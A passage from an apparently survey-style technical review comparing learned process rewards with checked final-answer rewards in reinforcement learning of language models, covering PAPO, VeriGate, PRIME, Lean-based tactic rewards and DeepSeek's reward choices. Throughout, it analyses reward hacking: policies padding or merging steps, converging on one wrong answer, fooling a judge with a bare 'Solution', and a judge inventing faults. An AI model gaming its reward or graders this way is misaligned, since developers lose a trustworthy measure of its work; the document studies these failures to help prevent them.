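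PAPO can discourage wrong reasoning that happens to reach a right answer, which checking the answer alone can't do. If only one of the four solutions with right answers in the example scored 0.5, its advantage would be −0.73. This works only if the judge detects the flaw, and PAPO equally penalizes a sound solution that the judge marks down by mistake.

The policy can still pad correct solutions. In one control run, Tan and colleagues replaced the judge's score with response length, again counting it only for correct solutions. Accuracy rose to 47.0% and then fell to 40.5%, so a bad process signal can damage the policy even when only correct solutions earn it.

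Tan and colleagues checked whether their judge favours length. On 332 correct solutions, it agreed with human graders on 94.6% overall and on 94.0% of the longest quarter. These solutions came from the untrained model, however, and PAPO's responses later grew to about 4,600 tokens. Some of that growth was useful. On problems that both policies solved, 47.7% of PAPO's responses contained an explicit check, compared with 22.7% for the checked-answer policy. It is unknown how much of the rest was padding.

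### The same gate for code

Fan, Zhang and colleagues (2025) apply the idea to programming in *ReCode*, using a method they earlier called Posterior-GRPO. A program earns 1 point for following the required format and 1 for passing every test. The reasoning that precedes the program earns a further score between 0 and 1, but only if the program passes every test.

Qwen2.5-Coder-7B-Instruct averaged 58.5% on coding benchmarks after this training, compared with 54.9% after training on format and tests alone and 50.4% before training. In the example group above, this reward gives advantages of +1.26, +0.70 and −0.98, so it separates the right solutions even less than multiplication does. Its 3.6-point gain over format and tests alone suggests that weak separation may not fully explain why multiplication helped so little in PAPO. Multiplication may also have helped little because it gives a right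 solution no reward if the judge scores it 0, whereas here a passing program always gets a higher reward than a failing one.

The reasoning score comes from a reward model trained on pairs of better and worse explanations. Fan and colleagues generated these pairs with a language model, partly by removing redundant steps to make the better version. This should train the reward model to give padding lower scores, which ordinary PRM labels don't do. But on 219 pairs of sound and flawed reasoning, it scored the sound one higher only 62.6% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. A policy could therefore raise its score through features other than soundness. Fan and colleagues warn that simply adding the score to the reward would let the policy inflate the score without writing better programs. Their gate limits this problem to programs that already pass.

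### Using the PRM when every attempt fails

VeriGate does the reverse of PAPO. When a group contains both right and wrong answers, it uses ordinary GRPO with checked rewards. It uses the PRM only when all eight answers are wrong and the checked rewards would give GRPO no training signal. Each step then gets the sum of its own score and all later scores, and the code normalises these sums over every step in the group.

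The averages below cover six benchmarks and a 1.5-billion-parameter policy. Training on checked answers alone gave 24.8%.

| Process reward | PRM on every problem | PRM only when all attempts fail |
|---|---|---|
| Product of step scores | 10.0% | 26.7% |
| Sum of later step scores | 21.7% | 27.8% |

Restricting the PRM to failed groups mattered much more than the choice of formula. The full method gained 3.0 points over checked answers with this policy, and more than two thirds of that came from one benchmark, AMC. With a 7-billion-parameter policy, the gain was 1.6 points. The paper's headline gains of about 20% and 12% are averages of relative improvements, which look large when the starting accuracy is low.

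Summing later scores still rewards padding among wrong solutions. For example, a group might consist of solution A from the earlier tables, which has a mistake in step 3, and a copy with ten fillers added. The faulty step gets an advantage of −1.06 in the original but +1.31 in the padded copy, because so much high-scoring text follows it there. The last filler gets −1.27 because nothing follows it, which should limit padding. But even good closing steps tend to get negative advantages for the same reason.

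*VeriGate* proves that adding the same amount to all the summed rewards in a group leaves the advantages unchanged. This doesn't rule out padding, because if the PRM raises every step's score by the same amount, the sums rise more where more steps remain, so longer solutions still gain.

The policy has many chances to exploit this. The 1.5-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 45.6% of the MATH training problems at the start of training, and on 39.9% after one pass through the data.

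The VeriGate team tested for reward hacking by scoring solutions with the Qwen PRM used in training and with Math-Shepherd, which they had held out. A policy trained on the product of the Qwen PRM's scores got 0.51 from that PRM but 0.03 from Math-Shepherd. The VeriGate policy got 0.20 and 0.14, so it had adapted less to the Qwen PRM in particular. But both policies had a checked reward of only about 0.02 in this comparison, so VeriGate's higher Math-Shepherd score didn't come with more correct answers. In the policy trained on the product, wrong solutions with high PRM scores were longer and had more steps, but the team didn't measure this for VeriGate.

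### Rewarding the correct start of a wrong solution

Liu and colleagues, who use the PRM only to find the first mistake, examined 3,000 wrong solutions and found that 88% began with at least one correct step. On average, the correct part made up 34% of the steps. They also tested whether these beginnings were worth keeping. For 8 of 30 AIME 2025 problems, all 32 full attempts failed, but at least one of 32 continuations from a correct beginning succeeded.

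Suppose a group has one right solution and three wrong ones, each with a correct beginning that makes up 34% of its text. The right solution earns 1, and the reward of 0.5 on the correct beginning gives each wrong one an average of 0.17. The group average is about 0.38, which gives these advantages:

- +0.62 for the right solution
- +0.12 for the correct beginnings
- −0.38 for the text from the first mistake onwards.

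If all four solutions were wrong, the average would be 0.17, and the correct beginnings would get an advantage of +0.33. The policy can therefore learn from problems it has never solved. When most solutions in a group are right, even a correct beginning can score below the average and get a negative advantage. Liu and colleagues found that raising these negative advantages to zero worked better for the instruction-tuned model.

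The version that counters step inflation removes as many tokens from the end of the rewarded text as the question contains. It slightly outperformed checked answers alone on the 4-billion-parameter base model and on the other two models, where it averaged 38.0% versus 36.6% and 44.8% versus 42.9%. Each figure is an average over eight benchmarks, with 16 samples per problem.

This method handles padding in right solutions better than PAPO because the PRM never scores those solutions, so extra steps neither raise nor lower the reward. Wrong reasoning with a right answer still earns the full reward. In wrong solutions, filler before the first mistake can still earn credit once it is longer than the part the method cuts off. Liu and colleagues acknowledge this weakness and tracked the number of steps during training.

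### Removing the average score of wrong solutions

Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati (2026), in *Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning*, score every solution with a method called PROGRS. It averages the step scores over short windows and marks down windows whose scores vary widely. It then subtracts the average score of the group's wrong solutions from each wrong solution's score, while right solutions keep their full scores. Finally, it multiplies the resulting score by a weight and adds it to the usual advantage.

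In one example, the policy had to maximise an expression in four variables. It assumed all four were equal and got 3/4 instead of (1 + √5)/4. Its fluent but wrong solution scored 0.736. The wrong solutions in its group averaged 0.643, so this one kept a bonus of only 0.093 before weighting.

A 1.5-billion-parameter policy trained this way reached 74.9% on MATH-500, compared with 69.7% for a policy trained on checked answers with twice as many samples per problem. Without the subtraction, it reached 67.8%. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained the same way scored highest on three benchmarks, but got 57.0% on AMC23, where one of the policies trained on checked answers got 66.0%.

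The subtraction applies only to wrong solutions, so it makes wrong answers less likely, much as giving the checked answer more weight would. Some of the gain may come from this effect. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues argue that the subtraction reduces noise without changing the average update, which would be true if they subtracted the same number from every solution.

Two exploits remain. When every answer in a group is wrong, the solutions the PRM scores highest still get a positive advantage. When every answer is right, all the solutions get a positive bonus, and padding increases that bonus if it raises the process score. However, responses on MATH-500 averaged 684 tokens, compared with 671 for the checked-answer policy, so there was no sign of runaway padding. Without the subtraction, they averaged 700.

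### Retraining the PRM on checked answers

All the methods described so far use a fixed scorer, which the policy can gradually learn to exploit. PRIME instead updates its PRM throughout training, without step labels.

It builds on *Free Process Rewards without Process Labels* (2024), which defines the reward for a whole solution as log(π_φ / π_ref), where π_φ and π_ref are the probabilities that the reward model and a fixed reference model assign to the solution. The probability of a text is the product of its token probabilities, so the logarithm splits into a sum with one term per token. A developer can therefore train the reward model only to tell right solutions from wrong ones and still get a reward for every token. If the reward model gives a token a probability of 0.6 and the reference model gives it 0.5, the token's reward is log(0.6/0.5), or about 0.18, whereas equal probabilities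 would give a reward of zero.

According to the survey *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024), PRIME trains its process reward model on each new batch of solutions, labelling each solution right or wrong by its checked final answer. It then combines the process returns with the checked rewards to compute the advantages. If the policy starts writing filler in wrong solutions, the next update can train the reward model to score that filler lower. Filler that appears mainly in right solutions isn't corrected this way, because the whole solution is labelled right. For the same reason, the reward model learns to favour wrong reasoning that reaches a right answer.

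In Cheng and colleagues' comparison, the PRIME model averaged 48.9% on the five benchmarks in the first table. Without AMC23, it averaged about 46.7%, slightly above PURE's mixed run at 46.0%. This comparison is rough because the two models had different training recipes, but it doesn't support PURE's large lead in the full averages.

### Giving some steps more weight

Li, Wang and colleagues, in *Step-GRPO*, add a process reward to the checked answer without any gate. They weight format, accuracy and process rewards in the ratio 1:4:3. To try to prevent reward hacking, they use step weights, inspired by the attention mechanism in language models, that favour early steps and steps with high scores. They then divide the weighted average by ln(n + e), where n is the number of steps and e is about 2.718.

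This formula nearly hides the mistake in solution A. With the paper's settings, the faulty step gets less than 1% of the weight, compared with 20% in a plain average. A's process reward is 0.43, close to the 0.47 for B, the correct solution with four steps. The checked answer is therefore the main thing that distinguishes them.

The division also gives a higher reward for fewer steps. If every step scores 0.9, four steps earn 0.47, but the same text written as one step earns 0.69. A policy can get this extra reward by merging its steps, even when the answer is right.

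Li and colleagues trained two 1.5-billion-parameter models. The stronger one improved from 28.7% to 36.7% on AIME 2024 and from 84.6% to 88.0% on MATH-500, and its AIME responses shrank from 11,815 tokens to 2,779. Li and colleagues credit the step weighting with reducing unnecessary reasoning and reward hacking. But training also limited the context to about 4,000 tokens, which would have pushed the policy towards shorter answers anyway. They report token counts, but we can't tell from these whether the policy merged its steps.

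### Small models and best checkpoints

The policies in these studies had between 1.5 and 14 billion parameters, and most of the tests were in mathematics. Larger models may find exploits that these did not, but they also solve more problems, so checked answers can guide training more often. Several comparisons rely on very small tests, such as AIME, where one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points, and AMC23, where one is worth 2.5.

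PURE's runs on the mathematics models lasted 500 updates, VeriGate's 800 or 900, and PAPO's about 1,090, so an exploit that takes longer to develop would not have appeared.

Reporting only the best checkpoint can also hide a late decline. Cheng and colleagues report the best checkpoint for each benchmark comparison, while Tan and colleagues give both peak and final results for their control runs. The control run that rewarded length in correct solutions peaked 2 points above the matching checked-answer run but ended 2.5 points below it.

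## Are learned step rewards easier to exploit than a checked final answer?

Training has collapsed more often and more quickly with learned step rewards than with rewards for a checked final answer. But a PRM differs from a final-answer check both in being a learned model and in scoring every step instead of only the result. Most comparisons change both, so they can't show which difference makes the reward easier to exploit.

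### Four kinds of reward

A dense reward scores many parts of a solution, while a sparse reward gives a single score for the whole. A checked reward comes from a fixed rule or program, while a learned reward comes from a trained model.

| | Checked | Learned |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse | A rule compares the final answer with the known one | An ORM or a language-model judge scores the whole solution |
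| Dense | A proof assistant checks each line of a formal proof | A PRM scores each step |

A PRM differs from a checked final answer in two ways, because its reward is both learned and dense. *Math-Shepherd* and *DeepSeekMath* compared PRMs with ORMs, which are also learned, so those comparisons changed only the density of the reward. Tan and colleagues call the judge in their experiments a PRM, but it gives a learned, sparse reward, as an ORM does.

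### Does scoring every step add openings?

Suppose a PRM has a 5% chance of overrating any one step, and its mistakes are independent. The chance that a 20-step solution contains at least one overrated step is

1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64

If a judge overrates 5% of the steps it scores and the training code adds up the step scores, every overrated step brings extra reward. A policy that writes 40 steps instead of 20 gets twice as many overrated steps on average. A judge with the same error rate that scores the solution only once overrates it 5% of the time.

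The argument fails if the reward is the lowest step score. Overrating a good step then changes nothing, and a wrong solution scores well only if the PRM misses every wrong step in it. With three wrong steps, the chance of missing all three is 0.05³, or 1 in 8,000, far below the 5% for a single judge. By this reasoning, scoring every step makes a reward harder to exploit.

This reply holds only if the PRM misses few wrong steps and the mistakes in a solution are unrelated. The Qwen PRM accepted more than half of the wrong steps in Agrawal and colleagues' test. If a PRM misses half of all wrong steps, and each miss is independent, a solution with three wrong steps passes one time in eight. Related mistakes raise that chance, because a PRM that misses one misuse of a theorem will probably miss the next.

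The policy also influences how many wrong steps the PRM has to miss for a wrong solution to pass. If the PRM misses 5% of wrong steps and 64 wrong solutions contain one wrong step each, the chance that at least one passes is 96%. If they contain three each, the chance is 0.8%. Training then increases the share of solutions like the ones that passed. A bare announcement contains no wrong step, so the minimum rule doesn't protect against it.

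### Can final results replace step labels?

If training needed step labels to work, developers might have to accept a reward that policies can exploit. Jia and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, final results are nearly as informative. They consider n recorded solutions, each with only its total reward. An algorithm chooses, from a set of candidate step-reward functions, the one whose totals best fit the recorded totals. For any policy, the gap between its true average reward and the average that the chosen function predicts is then at most roughly

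H^1.5 × √(C × log(M/δ) / n)

H is the number of steps, M is the number of candidate functions, and δ is the chance that the bound fails. C measures how well the data cover the policy's behaviour. It is the largest ratio of how often the policy takes a given step in a given situation to how often the recorded solutions did.

The proof assumes that what follows a situation doesn't depend on the path that led there, which makes it possible to learn about step rewards from totals. On a single path, a function could overrate one step by 0.3, underrate the next by 0.3 and still get the total right. But if several paths reach the same situation with different errors, the error on what follows can't cancel all of them, so some totals come out wrong. The theorem also assumes that the recorded totals are sums of the true step rewards, that the candidates include the true function, and that C has a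 limit.

Language models fit these conditions poorly. A model's situation at each step is the question plus all the text so far, so only one path leads to each situation. Jia and colleagues acknowledge that, for text generated token by token, covering each step essentially means covering whole solutions. If a new policy is twice as likely as the old one to write each of 20 particular steps, C is at least 2²⁰, or about a million, and the amount of data required grows in proportion to C.

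The theorem also applies only to data collected in advance. *Outcome-Based Online Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Jia and colleagues, 2025) studies agents that gather their own data as they learn. It gives an algorithm that learns efficiently from final results under broad conditions. But it also constructs a two-step problem in which the number of attempts needed grows exponentially with the complexity of the reward function, while with step rewards it grows only quadratically. The paper also shows that fitting a reward model first and optimising it afterwards can fail permanently, because the agent may stop visiting the situations that would correct the model.

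None of this shows which reward is easier to exploit. The theorem limits the errors caused by too little data, but a PRM's labels can also measure the wrong thing. More data wouldn't stop a PRM trained on sampled endings from scoring restatements highly. C also grows as a policy produces more text that is rare in the recorded solutions, so the bound is weakest for a policy that has learned to exploit its reward.

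### Step rewards from a proof assistant

The proof assistant Lean checks formal proofs built from commands called tactics and reports which tactics contain errors. *Process-Verified Reinforcement Learning for Theorem Proving via Lean* (Kim and Yun, 2026) used these reports as step rewards for two 7-billion-parameter models. Every tactic in an accepted proof earned 1. In a failed proof, the tactics before the first error earned −0.05 and the rest earned −0.1. Training subtracted the group's success rate from each reward and applied the result to the tactic's first token.

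The table shows the share of theorems that one of the models, STP-Lean, proved within 64 attempts. MiniF2F contains mostly competition problems, and ProofNet contains undergraduate mathematics.

| Reward | MiniF2F | ProofNet |
|---|---|---|
| None (before training) | 56.7% | 19.1% |
| Whole proof | 57.9% | 19.0% |
| Tactics | 56.8% | 17.9% |
| Whole proof + tactics | 59.2% | 19.0% |

The tactic reward levelled off early when Kim and Yun used it alone, but training didn't collapse. Average proof length stayed stable under all three rewards. Combining the rewards worked best on MiniF2F, but with the second model it beat the whole-proof reward by less than one point on each test.

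The formula helps explain why padding didn't appear. If a quarter of the proofs in a group succeed, each tactic in an accepted proof gets 1 − 0.25 = +0.75, while the tactics in failed proofs get −0.30 or −0.35. A failed proof can't gain from its valid tactics, so even the tactic reward depends on Lean's check of the whole proof.

Lean also confirms only that a tactic is valid, not that it brings the proof closer to completion. If every valid tactic had earned a point, a policy could have padded its failed proofs with valid but useless tactics. Checking each step stops false claims from earning reward, but it doesn't remove the incentive to pad.

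Other studies have made checked rewards denser, with mixed results. *Leanabell-Prover-V2* (2025) tried three finer rewards computed from Lean proofs. One did slightly better than a plain reward for success or failure, and the other two did slightly worse, including one based on how many open goals each tactic resolved. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (2026) found that rewarding a coding model for each test passed, instead of only for passing them all, made no statistically significant difference to reward hacking.

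*ACE-SQL* (2026) gives a less favourable example from training models to write database queries. One component selects the columns a query needs. Rewarding it for selecting exactly the right set improved it by 2.7 points, while partial credit improved it by only 0.8 and left the whole system 1.5 points worse than before training. The paper suggests that partial credit favoured sensible but incomplete selections, which would be reward hacking even though no learned model scored the steps. It also suggests that partial credit, as the denser reward, dominated the joint training of the system's two components, so reward hacking may not fully explain the worse results.

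### A learned judge that beat the checked answer

Rahman and colleagues report the best result for a learned reward. A 7-billion-parameter policy trained with their best judge averaged 47.4% over six mathematics benchmarks, compared with 43.9% when it was rewarded for checked final answers. The gap was about the same when they averaged 16 sampled solutions per problem. A control policy given random rewards didn't improve, so not just any reward signal would have produced the gain.

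The judge explains and marks each step, but the reward used only its final yes-or-no verdict and a check of the answer's format. The result therefore belongs in the table's cell for learned, sparse rewards. It shows that a learned reward can outperform a checked final answer, but it doesn't show that step scores can do so.

The judge's written explanations seem to have mattered most. A version that marked the steps without explaining them gave 44.1%, almost the same as checking final answers. The judge that wrote explanations may have helped by rejecting right answers with flawed reasoning, which a final-answer check can't do. Its training labels also came from a model much larger than the policy, so some of the gain may reflect knowledge transferred from that model.

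A sparse reward didn't prevent exploitation in these experiments. Without format rules, even the judge that gave only a verdict eventually failed. Rahman and colleagues also tried rewarding solutions that matched the most common answer among the policy's 16 attempts. This worked about as well as using checked answers for a while, but after 150 updates, accuracy collapsed because the policy had learned to give the same wrong answer every time.

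### When a checked answer gives no signal

Checked answers leave GRPO without a signal when a group's solutions are all right or all wrong. If each of G solutions is right with probability p, *VeriGate* gives the chance of this as

p^G + (1 − p)^G

With eight solutions, the chance that all are correct or all are wrong is under 1% when p is 0.5, but 43% when p is 0.9 and 85% when p is 0.02. A policy therefore learns most from problems of medium difficulty, and fewer of these remain as it improves. This happened in Tan and colleagues' run with checked answers.

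A model can keep failing hard problems for a long time during training. *VeriGate* reports that a 7-billion-parameter model failed every attempt on 79.2% of the problems in a difficult training set, and on 77.5% after one pass through the data. The policy may even get worse on such problems, because a penalty for drifting from the starting model still applies when the reward has no effect.

Gated methods use step scores to try to fill this gap, but the PRM is least reliable on hard problems, where those scores are most needed. In *VeriGate*'s tests, the product of the step scores matched correctness reasonably well on MATH-500 but much less well on the difficult training set, where many correct solutions got low scores.

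### Do policies learn to reason or to guess?

When only the final answer is checked, a lucky guess earns the same reward as a careful derivation. Wen, Liu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* that training still favours correct reasoning, as long as such reasoning leads to the right answer more often than flawed reasoning does.

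Suppose 40% of the solutions to a question reason correctly. Correct reasoning reaches the right answer 90% of the time, and flawed reasoning 30% of the time. The average reward is then 0.54 and the standard deviation is about 0.50, which gives these GRPO advantages:

| Solutions | Average advantage |
|---|---|
| Correct reasoning | +0.72 |
| Flawed reasoning | −0.48 |
| Flawed reasoning, right answer | +0.92 |

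On average, an update makes correct reasoning more likely, but it also reinforces each lucky solution, so a shortcut that reliably produces the right answer can become more common. Wen and colleagues acknowledge that their assumption can fail when a model has learned such shortcuts before reinforcement learning.

To test their argument, Wen and colleagues compared Qwen2.5-32B with DAPO-Qwen-32B, a version of the same model trained on checked answers. The usual measure, Pass@K, is the share of questions on which at least one of K attempts reaches the right answer. By this measure, the original model catches up with the trained one as K grows, which had led other researchers to suggest that training only makes existing solutions more frequent. Wen and colleagues' measure, CoT-Pass@K, counts an attempt only if both its reasoning and its final answer are correct.

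The two measures can differ greatly. If two of four attempts have the right answer but only one of those two uses correct reasoning, Pass@2 is 0.83 and CoT-Pass@2 is 0.50.

With the stricter measure, the trained model stayed clearly ahead of the untrained model on AIME 2024 and AIME 2025 for every K up to 1,024. The AIME 2025 result is more convincing because those problems appeared after the untrained model's data cutoff. The benefit was less apparent on MATH-500 and AMC23, where the untrained model already found sound solutions within a few attempts. There was no benefit on Minerva, which includes many physics questions.

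Wen and colleagues also repeated the training to see when reasoning improved. Correct reasoning became more common on AIME 2024 within the first 20 updates, but rewarding answers improved reasoning much more slowly than it improved the answers themselves. After 180 updates, the policy answered most of the easier training questions correctly almost every time, yet a substantial share of these correct answers still came from flawed reasoning.

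An 8-billion-parameter language model graded the reasoning, and it can make mistakes. Wen and colleagues had it grade each solution several times and checked some of its hardest decisions by hand. They never used its verdicts as a reward, so training did not reward the policy for exploiting the grader's mistakes.

### Errors in the answer checker

Rule-based answer checkers also make mistakes. *TinyV* (2025) finds that they often reject correct answers, mainly because the model's answer or the reference answer contains ordinary language. It also finds that these rejections slow training. According to *From Accuracy to Robustness* (2025), the problem grows as policies get stronger.

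Learned checkers recognise more of these answers. *Reasoning over mathematical objects* (2026) compared policies trained with each kind of checker and found that a strong learned checker is highly important when answers are hard to verify. But *From Accuracy to Robustness* reports that learned checkers, although more accurate on fixed tests, were more vulnerable to reward hacking in training. It recommends using rules alone where they rarely accept wrong answers or reject correct ones, and combining them with a learned checker elsewhere.

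Accepting a wrong answer is a more dangerous checker error than rejecting a right one, which wastes a good solution but gives the policy little to exploit. *Before the Model Learns the Bug* (2026) studied realistic bugs in checkers for mathematics, code and tool use, and found that optimisation exploited them to produce high rewards for incorrect work. The paper recommends testing a checker with many unusual inputs before training. Once developers find such a bug, repairing it is usually easier than retraining a PRM against text it has never seen.

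### Which difference matters more?

In the closest comparison between a learned and a checked reward, Tan and colleagues trained the same policy with each. Accuracy collapsed when the reward was a learned judge's score but fell by only a few points when it came from checking the final answer. Both rewards gave one score per solution, so reward density can't explain the collapse.

Reward density still matters when a learned model sets the reward. In Gao and colleagues' experiments, adding a learned outcome score to the checked answer neither helped nor hurt, while adding step scores caused a collapse. Rahman and colleagues' policy inflated its steps once the reward included the fraction marked correct. But their selective rule also used the step marks and gave higher accuracy than the verdict alone, so the effect of step marks depends heavily on how the reward uses them.

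Making checked rewards denser has usually changed little, which suggests that the main weakness is learned scoring. Scoring every step makes that weakness easier to exploit because the policy can collect the same overrated score many times in one solution. This is uncertain because the dense, checked rewards in these studies came from formal proofs, code and database queries, while most of the PRM failures came from mathematics in ordinary language.

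A direct test would compare all four kinds of reward on the same task. Kim and Yun didn't include a learned PRM, partly because Lean doesn't yet have the large labelled datasets needed to train one. Lean could produce these labels by marking the tactics in many generated proofs. Researchers could then train one model to predict each tactic's mark and another to predict whether the whole proof passes.

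Researchers would train the same policy on each model's scores and on Lean's own results, using the same theorems and the same rule for combining step rewards. That rule would have to give some positive reward to valid tactics in failed proofs, because otherwise padding could never increase the reward. Lean would measure true success in every run. If only the policies trained on learned scores collapsed, learned scoring would be the cause. If policies also padded their proofs when Lean marked every tactic, rewarding each step would be a problem even without learned scoring.

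## Why did laboratories turn away from learned process rewards, and have they come back?

Laboratories have had to choose their rewards without a test of this kind. DeepSeek, a Chinese laboratory, has documented its choices most fully. It experimented with learned step rewards in 2024 and rejected them in January 2025. By November 2025 it was again training on a learned reward, but one that scores whole proofs.

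### What laboratories used in 2024

Learned rewards looked promising in early 2024. *DeepSeekMath* compared GRPO under a learned reward with a simpler method that trained only on solutions with a correct final answer. GRPO did better, and it improved further when the reward scored each step. But the simpler method reinforced every correct solution equally and never penalised a wrong one, so GRPO might have beaten it with any sensible reward.

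Retraining the reward model during the run also improved accuracy, mostly in the first of two rounds. The team named better PRMs as a goal for future work. When it described how it trained the released 7-billion-parameter model, it didn't specify whether the reward came from step scores.

Alibaba's Qwen team used a learned reward in 2024 too, but it scored whole solutions. According to the *Qwen2.5-Math Technical Report* (2024), the team wanted feedback on intermediate steps as well as on answers. Yet its reward model gives each solution a single number, and it learned from groups of six solutions that the team had sorted only by whether the final answer was right. It is therefore an ORM. The team combined its score with a check of the answer:

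reward = σ(0.5 × learned score) + (checked reward − 1)

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, so the reward is always positive for a right solution and negative for a wrong one. A right solution with a learned score of −2 gets 0.27, while a wrong one with a learned score of 2 gets −0.27.

When the solutions in a group were all correct or all incorrect, the learned score alone could still determine their ranking. The Qwen team made such groups rare, at least at first, by keeping only problems that its models had solved in two to five of eight attempts. If a policy solves a problem a quarter of the time, the chance that all 32 of its training attempts fail is about 1 in 10,000.

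### DeepSeek's account of what went wrong

In January 2025, DeepSeek presented DeepSeek-R1-Zero, a reasoning model trained without a learned reward. According to *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), a rule checked the final answer to each mathematics problem, test cases checked each program, and another reward covered the response's format. Accuracy on AIME 2024 rose from 15.6% to 77.9%.

The team left out learned reward models for both steps and outcomes. It had observed that policies exploit them in large-scale reinforcement learning, and retraining them takes computing power and complicates the process. The supplement to the version in the journal *Nature*, *DeepSeek-R1 incentivizes reasoning in LLMs through reinforcement learning*, has a section on unsuccessful attempts that gives three problems with PRMs:

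- It is hard to define a step in general reasoning.
- It is hard to determine whether a step is correct. Automatic labels may be poor, and human labelling doesn't scale.
- A learned PRM "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and retraining it adds cost and complexity.

DeepSeek still found PRMs good at ranking a policy's best responses and at guiding search. But in its experiments, PRMs brought limited benefits to large-scale reinforcement learning compared with the extra computation they required. DeepSeek adds that its failures don't prove that PRMs can't produce good reasoning models.

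DeepSeek gives no numbers for these experiments, and none of the 16 figures and 29 tables in the supplement covers PRMs. Outsiders therefore can't tell how DeepSeek combined the step scores or how soon the policy began to exploit them. DeepSeek's claim that reward hacking is inevitable is too strong for step rewards, since two of Gadetsky and colleagues' policies completed their training on PRM scores alone without collapsing. The 2022 paper DeepSeek cites for the claim, by Leo Gao and colleagues, studied reward models that score whole responses.

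The reward hacking that DeepSeek did document came from a different reward model, which scored helpfulness. DeepSeek built it from 66,000 pairs of responses to questions that didn't test reasoning. The team added this reward to DeepSeek-R1's training only for the last 400 of 1,700 updates, because they found that longer training with it could lead to reward hacking.

### Exploitation, cost and long reasoning

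PRMs are expensive partly because policies can exploit them, so a developer needs new step labels as the policy changes instead of labelling only once. Long solutions add to the expense. With eight sampled endings per step, as in *Math-Shepherd*, labelling a solution of five equal steps means generating about 16 times as much text as the solution contains. For a solution of 200 equal steps, it means generating about 800 times as much.

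DeepSeek's solutions had become much longer. The limit was 1,024 tokens in *DeepSeekMath*, but 32,768 and later 65,536 for R1-Zero.

Long reasoning also makes step scores harder to interpret, because the policy revises its own work. In one example, R1-Zero starts to solve √(a − √(a + x)) = x by squaring both sides, then writes "Wait, wait" and goes back over the problem. If a policy makes a mistake, corrects it and reaches the right answer, a PRM that checks each step for errors will still give the mistaken step a low score. When the reward is the lowest step score, the corrected solution may receive no more reward than one that never fixes the mistake.

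The same problem affects PRMs trained on sampled endings. The supplement explains that PPO's value model has trouble predicting the final reward from part of a long response, because the policy may later revise or contradict what it has written. These PRMs have to make nearly the same prediction. DeepSeek had similar trouble when it tried tree search, which also needs a model to score unfinished solutions.

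R1-Zero's training settings would have made a fixed PRM easier to exploit. The penalty for drifting from the reference model had a weight of 0.001, compared with 0.04 in DeepSeekMath, and the team replaced the reference model with the current policy every 400 updates. The policy could therefore move far from its starting point and produce text unlike the PRM's training data. A PRM may be less accurate on such text, while a rule that checks answers works equally well on it.

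Without published runs, we can't tell whether exploitation alone would have led DeepSeek to drop PRMs. How it handled the helpfulness model suggests that having checked answers mattered at least as much. DeepSeek limited how long it trained with that model but kept it despite the reward hacking, presumably because no rule can check whether a response is helpful. In mathematics and code, DeepSeek already had a rule that worked well, so a PRM had to add a lot to justify its risks and costs.

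DeepSeek still recommends some learned models. In the supplement, it suggests using a language model to compare a short answer with the known one, and describes this as robust against reward hacking. That is too optimistic as a general rule, because Zhao and colleagues' policy learned to fool such a judge with responses as short as "Solution".

### Did many laboratories turn away?

Other laboratories also trained reasoning models without PRMs, but gave different reasons. Moonshot AI, another Chinese company, said its simple design for training Kimi k1.5 worked well without PRMs, value models or tree search.

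Nvidia's *AceReason-Nemotron* (2025) used a rule to check each answer and gave every token in a response the same advantage. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026), from the software company JetBrains, explains that a program could check the answer to every training problem, so JetBrains did not need to train a reward model, whose noise might have dominated the training signal. This argument against learned rewards in general would apply even if no policy ever exploited them.

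These reports show that several laboratories preferred rewards based on checked answers. They don't show that many laboratories tried PRMs and then gave them up. DeepSeek is the clear case of one that did. Qwen's learned reward in 2024 was an ORM, and the team later tested PRMs on choosing solutions and finding errors, the kind of use that DeepSeek also found worthwhile. None of these documents describes how OpenAI, Anthropic or Google set the rewards for their own models.

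### What has come back

Laboratories and researchers have since returned to more detailed feedback on reasoning. None of the main forms is a PRM in the original sense.

| Signal | What gets a score | Learned? | Main guard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge that writes out its checks | Whole proof | Yes | A second model reviews the judge, and developers retrain it |
| Comparison with reference actions | Each action of an agent | No | The reference fixes the steps |
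| Teacher's probabilities | Each token | Yes | The reward disappears once the policy matches the teacher |

### A judge for whole proofs

Checking only final answers can reward wrong reasoning that reaches a right answer, and it doesn't work for the many proof problems that have no final answer. Shao, Luo and colleagues (2025) therefore trained DeepSeek's next mathematics model, DeepSeekMath-V2, with a learned judge as the reward, ten months after the company had ruled out learned rewards for reasoning.

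The judge reads a problem and a proof, describes any faults, and then scores the proof 1, 0.5 or 0, almost the same scale that PAPO's judge uses. The judge has to examine individual steps to find faults, but the reward is still one score for the whole proof. The team trained the judge on proofs that mathematical experts had scored, and rewarded it for giving scores close to the experts' scores.

This training let the judge give a bad proof the right score, invent the faults and still get the full reward. To prevent this, Shao and colleagues added a second model that checks whether the faults exist and justify the score, and they multiplied the judge's reward by this model's rating. The average rating of the judge's reports rose from 0.85 to 0.96, and the judge's scores remained as accurate as before. But the second model's ratings were both part of the reward and the measure of success, so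 some of this rise may come from reports that it rates highly but that are no more accurate.

The policy writes a proof followed by an assessment of its own work. If both follow the required format, the reward is

0.76 × proof score + 0.24 × accuracy of its own score × quality of its assessment

Accuracy is 1 minus the difference between the policy's score for its proof and the judge's. A worthless proof earns 0.24 if the policy gives an honest, well-argued assessment of it, and nothing if the policy calls it perfect. A perfect proof with an accurate assessment earns 1, so the policy gains most from finding and fixing its mistakes.

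As the policy improved, its errors became harder to spot, so the team retrained the judge between rounds. The judge examined each new proof several times, and the second model reviewed every report of a fault. If the second model confirmed enough of the reports that gave the lowest score, the proof received that score as its label. If it confirmed no report of a fault, the label was 1. The team discarded the remaining proofs or sent them to experts. In the last two rounds, this procedure replaced human labelling entirely.

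Repeated checks help with faults that the judge sometimes misses. If each reading has an independent 20% chance of detecting a fault, the chance that 64 readings all miss it is less than one in a million. But repetition doesn't help with faults that the judge always misses, which are the kind a policy can learn to exploit.

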